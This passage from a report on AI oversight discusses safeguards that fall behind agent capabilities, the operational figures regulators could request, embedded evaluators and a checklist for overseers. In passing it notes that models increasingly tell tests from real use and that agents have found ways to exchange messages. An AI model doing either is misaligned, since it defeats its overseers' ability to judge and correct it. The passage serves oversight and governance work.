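An update to an AI agent may change what it can do and where it makes mistakes. In their analysis of a coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues list the hazard that safeguards "do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". They therefore require that safeguards always be at least strong enough for the model in use, and that the organisation detect when they are not and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what the existing safeguards can handle.

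The second requirement matters because it allows for the developer being wrong. A company subject only to the first may conclude that it complies because its staff believe the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's staff seem to have believed this about their rebuilt repository in July.

Carlucci and colleagues describe two ways a mismatch could arise. It could arise suddenly, when a company gives its staff a new model before anyone has adjusted the monitoring that was calibrated to the old one. It could also arise gradually, as staff spend months approving more exceptions to the agent's permissions, removing monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewing more code with the same number of people. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all weaken control, so a problem that gets past one safeguard is more likely to get past the others.

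Restricting a model also requires someone with the authority to do it. Carlucci and colleagues studied public documents and found someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody with a matching power to reduce it. A company may have someone with that power and not mention them in its publications.

Detection is harder because the developer has to know what the model can do, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A good test result should therefore not be the only evidence. Unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, such as agents finding a way to exchange messages, is a sign that the staff's understanding of the model may be out of date.

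### What regulators need to hear

Dobbe describes three kinds of feedback that can keep an organisation's picture of a system up to date: audits, investigations and reporting systems. People may not use a reporting system if it is confusing, if nobody follows up their reports, or if they fear their reports will be used against them. Dobbe recommends audits that are not punitive and that cover every level, including the people the system affects.

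Incident reports are unavoidably incomplete because a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI, for example, did not know about the Medicare incident for weeks.

Regulators could learn more from routine figures on how well oversight is working. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers regularly disclose:

- how much of the agents' activity they monitor, and how long it takes to intervene after an alert;
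- how much code the agents write compared with what reviewers can handle, and how good a sample of the reviews is;
- how many exceptions to permissions exist, and how old they are.

Suppose 20 reviewers each spend 40 hours a week reviewing changes written by AI agents. If there are 1,000 changes a week, each reviewer gets 50 and has 48 minutes for each one. A year later, the same number of reviewers get 3,000 changes a week, which leaves 16 minutes for each. A regulator who sees these figures can ask whether the reviews are still careful, even if nobody has reported an incident.

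Some of the figures could help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing only summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence. They note that California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act require developers to publish or describe their safety measures, but that AI regulation generally does not require this kind of operational data. They also found that public documents did not say who in a company is responsible for reporting incidents.

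Evaluators who work inside a company could see problems before the company decides to report them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as a form of self-policing. In early October, the companies had not yet put either arrangement into practice.

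The value of embedded evaluators will depend on what they can see and whom they can tell. METR's inquiry at OpenAI, for example, did not cover how the staff had responded to the Hugging Face attack. To find wrong beliefs among staff, an evaluator needs access to their alerts, messages and decisions. Evaluators also need more independence than the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had. A regulator should therefore ask who pays an embedded evaluator, who can dismiss them, and whether they can report a problem without the company's permission.

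### Check whether the remedy worked

Attendance at a training course does not show that anyone's belief has changed, and a survey about trust may not show it either. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people with and without the notes rated the AI about equally, although the notes changed how some of them used it. Better signs that a remedy has failed are:

- Overseers can repeat the new error rate but check the same files as before.
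- After a warning, they reject more of the system's outputs of every kind, including the right ones.
- New employees make the mistake that the remedy was supposed to prevent, which suggests that it worked only in the memory of the people who attended.
- Reports of errors stop after an update, and nobody knows whether the errors have stopped too.
- Staff keep their own lists of cases to watch, because the official descriptions are wrong or out of date.
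- Checks find few errors, but an independent review of the same outputs finds many.

The following checklist can help an organisation judge whether its oversight is based on correct beliefs about the version of the system now in use. It works for a single caseworker or a regulator.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| What must this overseer believe in order to act safely? | A written list that links each belief to a decision, dated after the last major change |
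| What does she believe now? | Her predictions for each important type of case, made before she saw the results |
| What is true? | A review of randomly chosen cases that does not depend on complaints or on the system's own records |
| Can she recognise the cases that need checking? | A test that uses only the information on her normal screen |
| How soon would she notice if errors became four times as common? | The number of checks, the number of errors that triggers an investigation, and the time this takes |
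| Can she act on what she knows? | Records of what happened when she or a colleague last objected |
| What happens if she is wrong? | A trial in which someone notices a deliberate mistake and reverses it in time |
| Who tells her about updates? | The last notice, including the cases on which the new version is worse |
| Who can restrict or stop the system? | The name of a person who has done it, at least in an exercise |
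| Does what she learns reach the people above her? | A recent case in which a manager or regulator changed a decision because of it |
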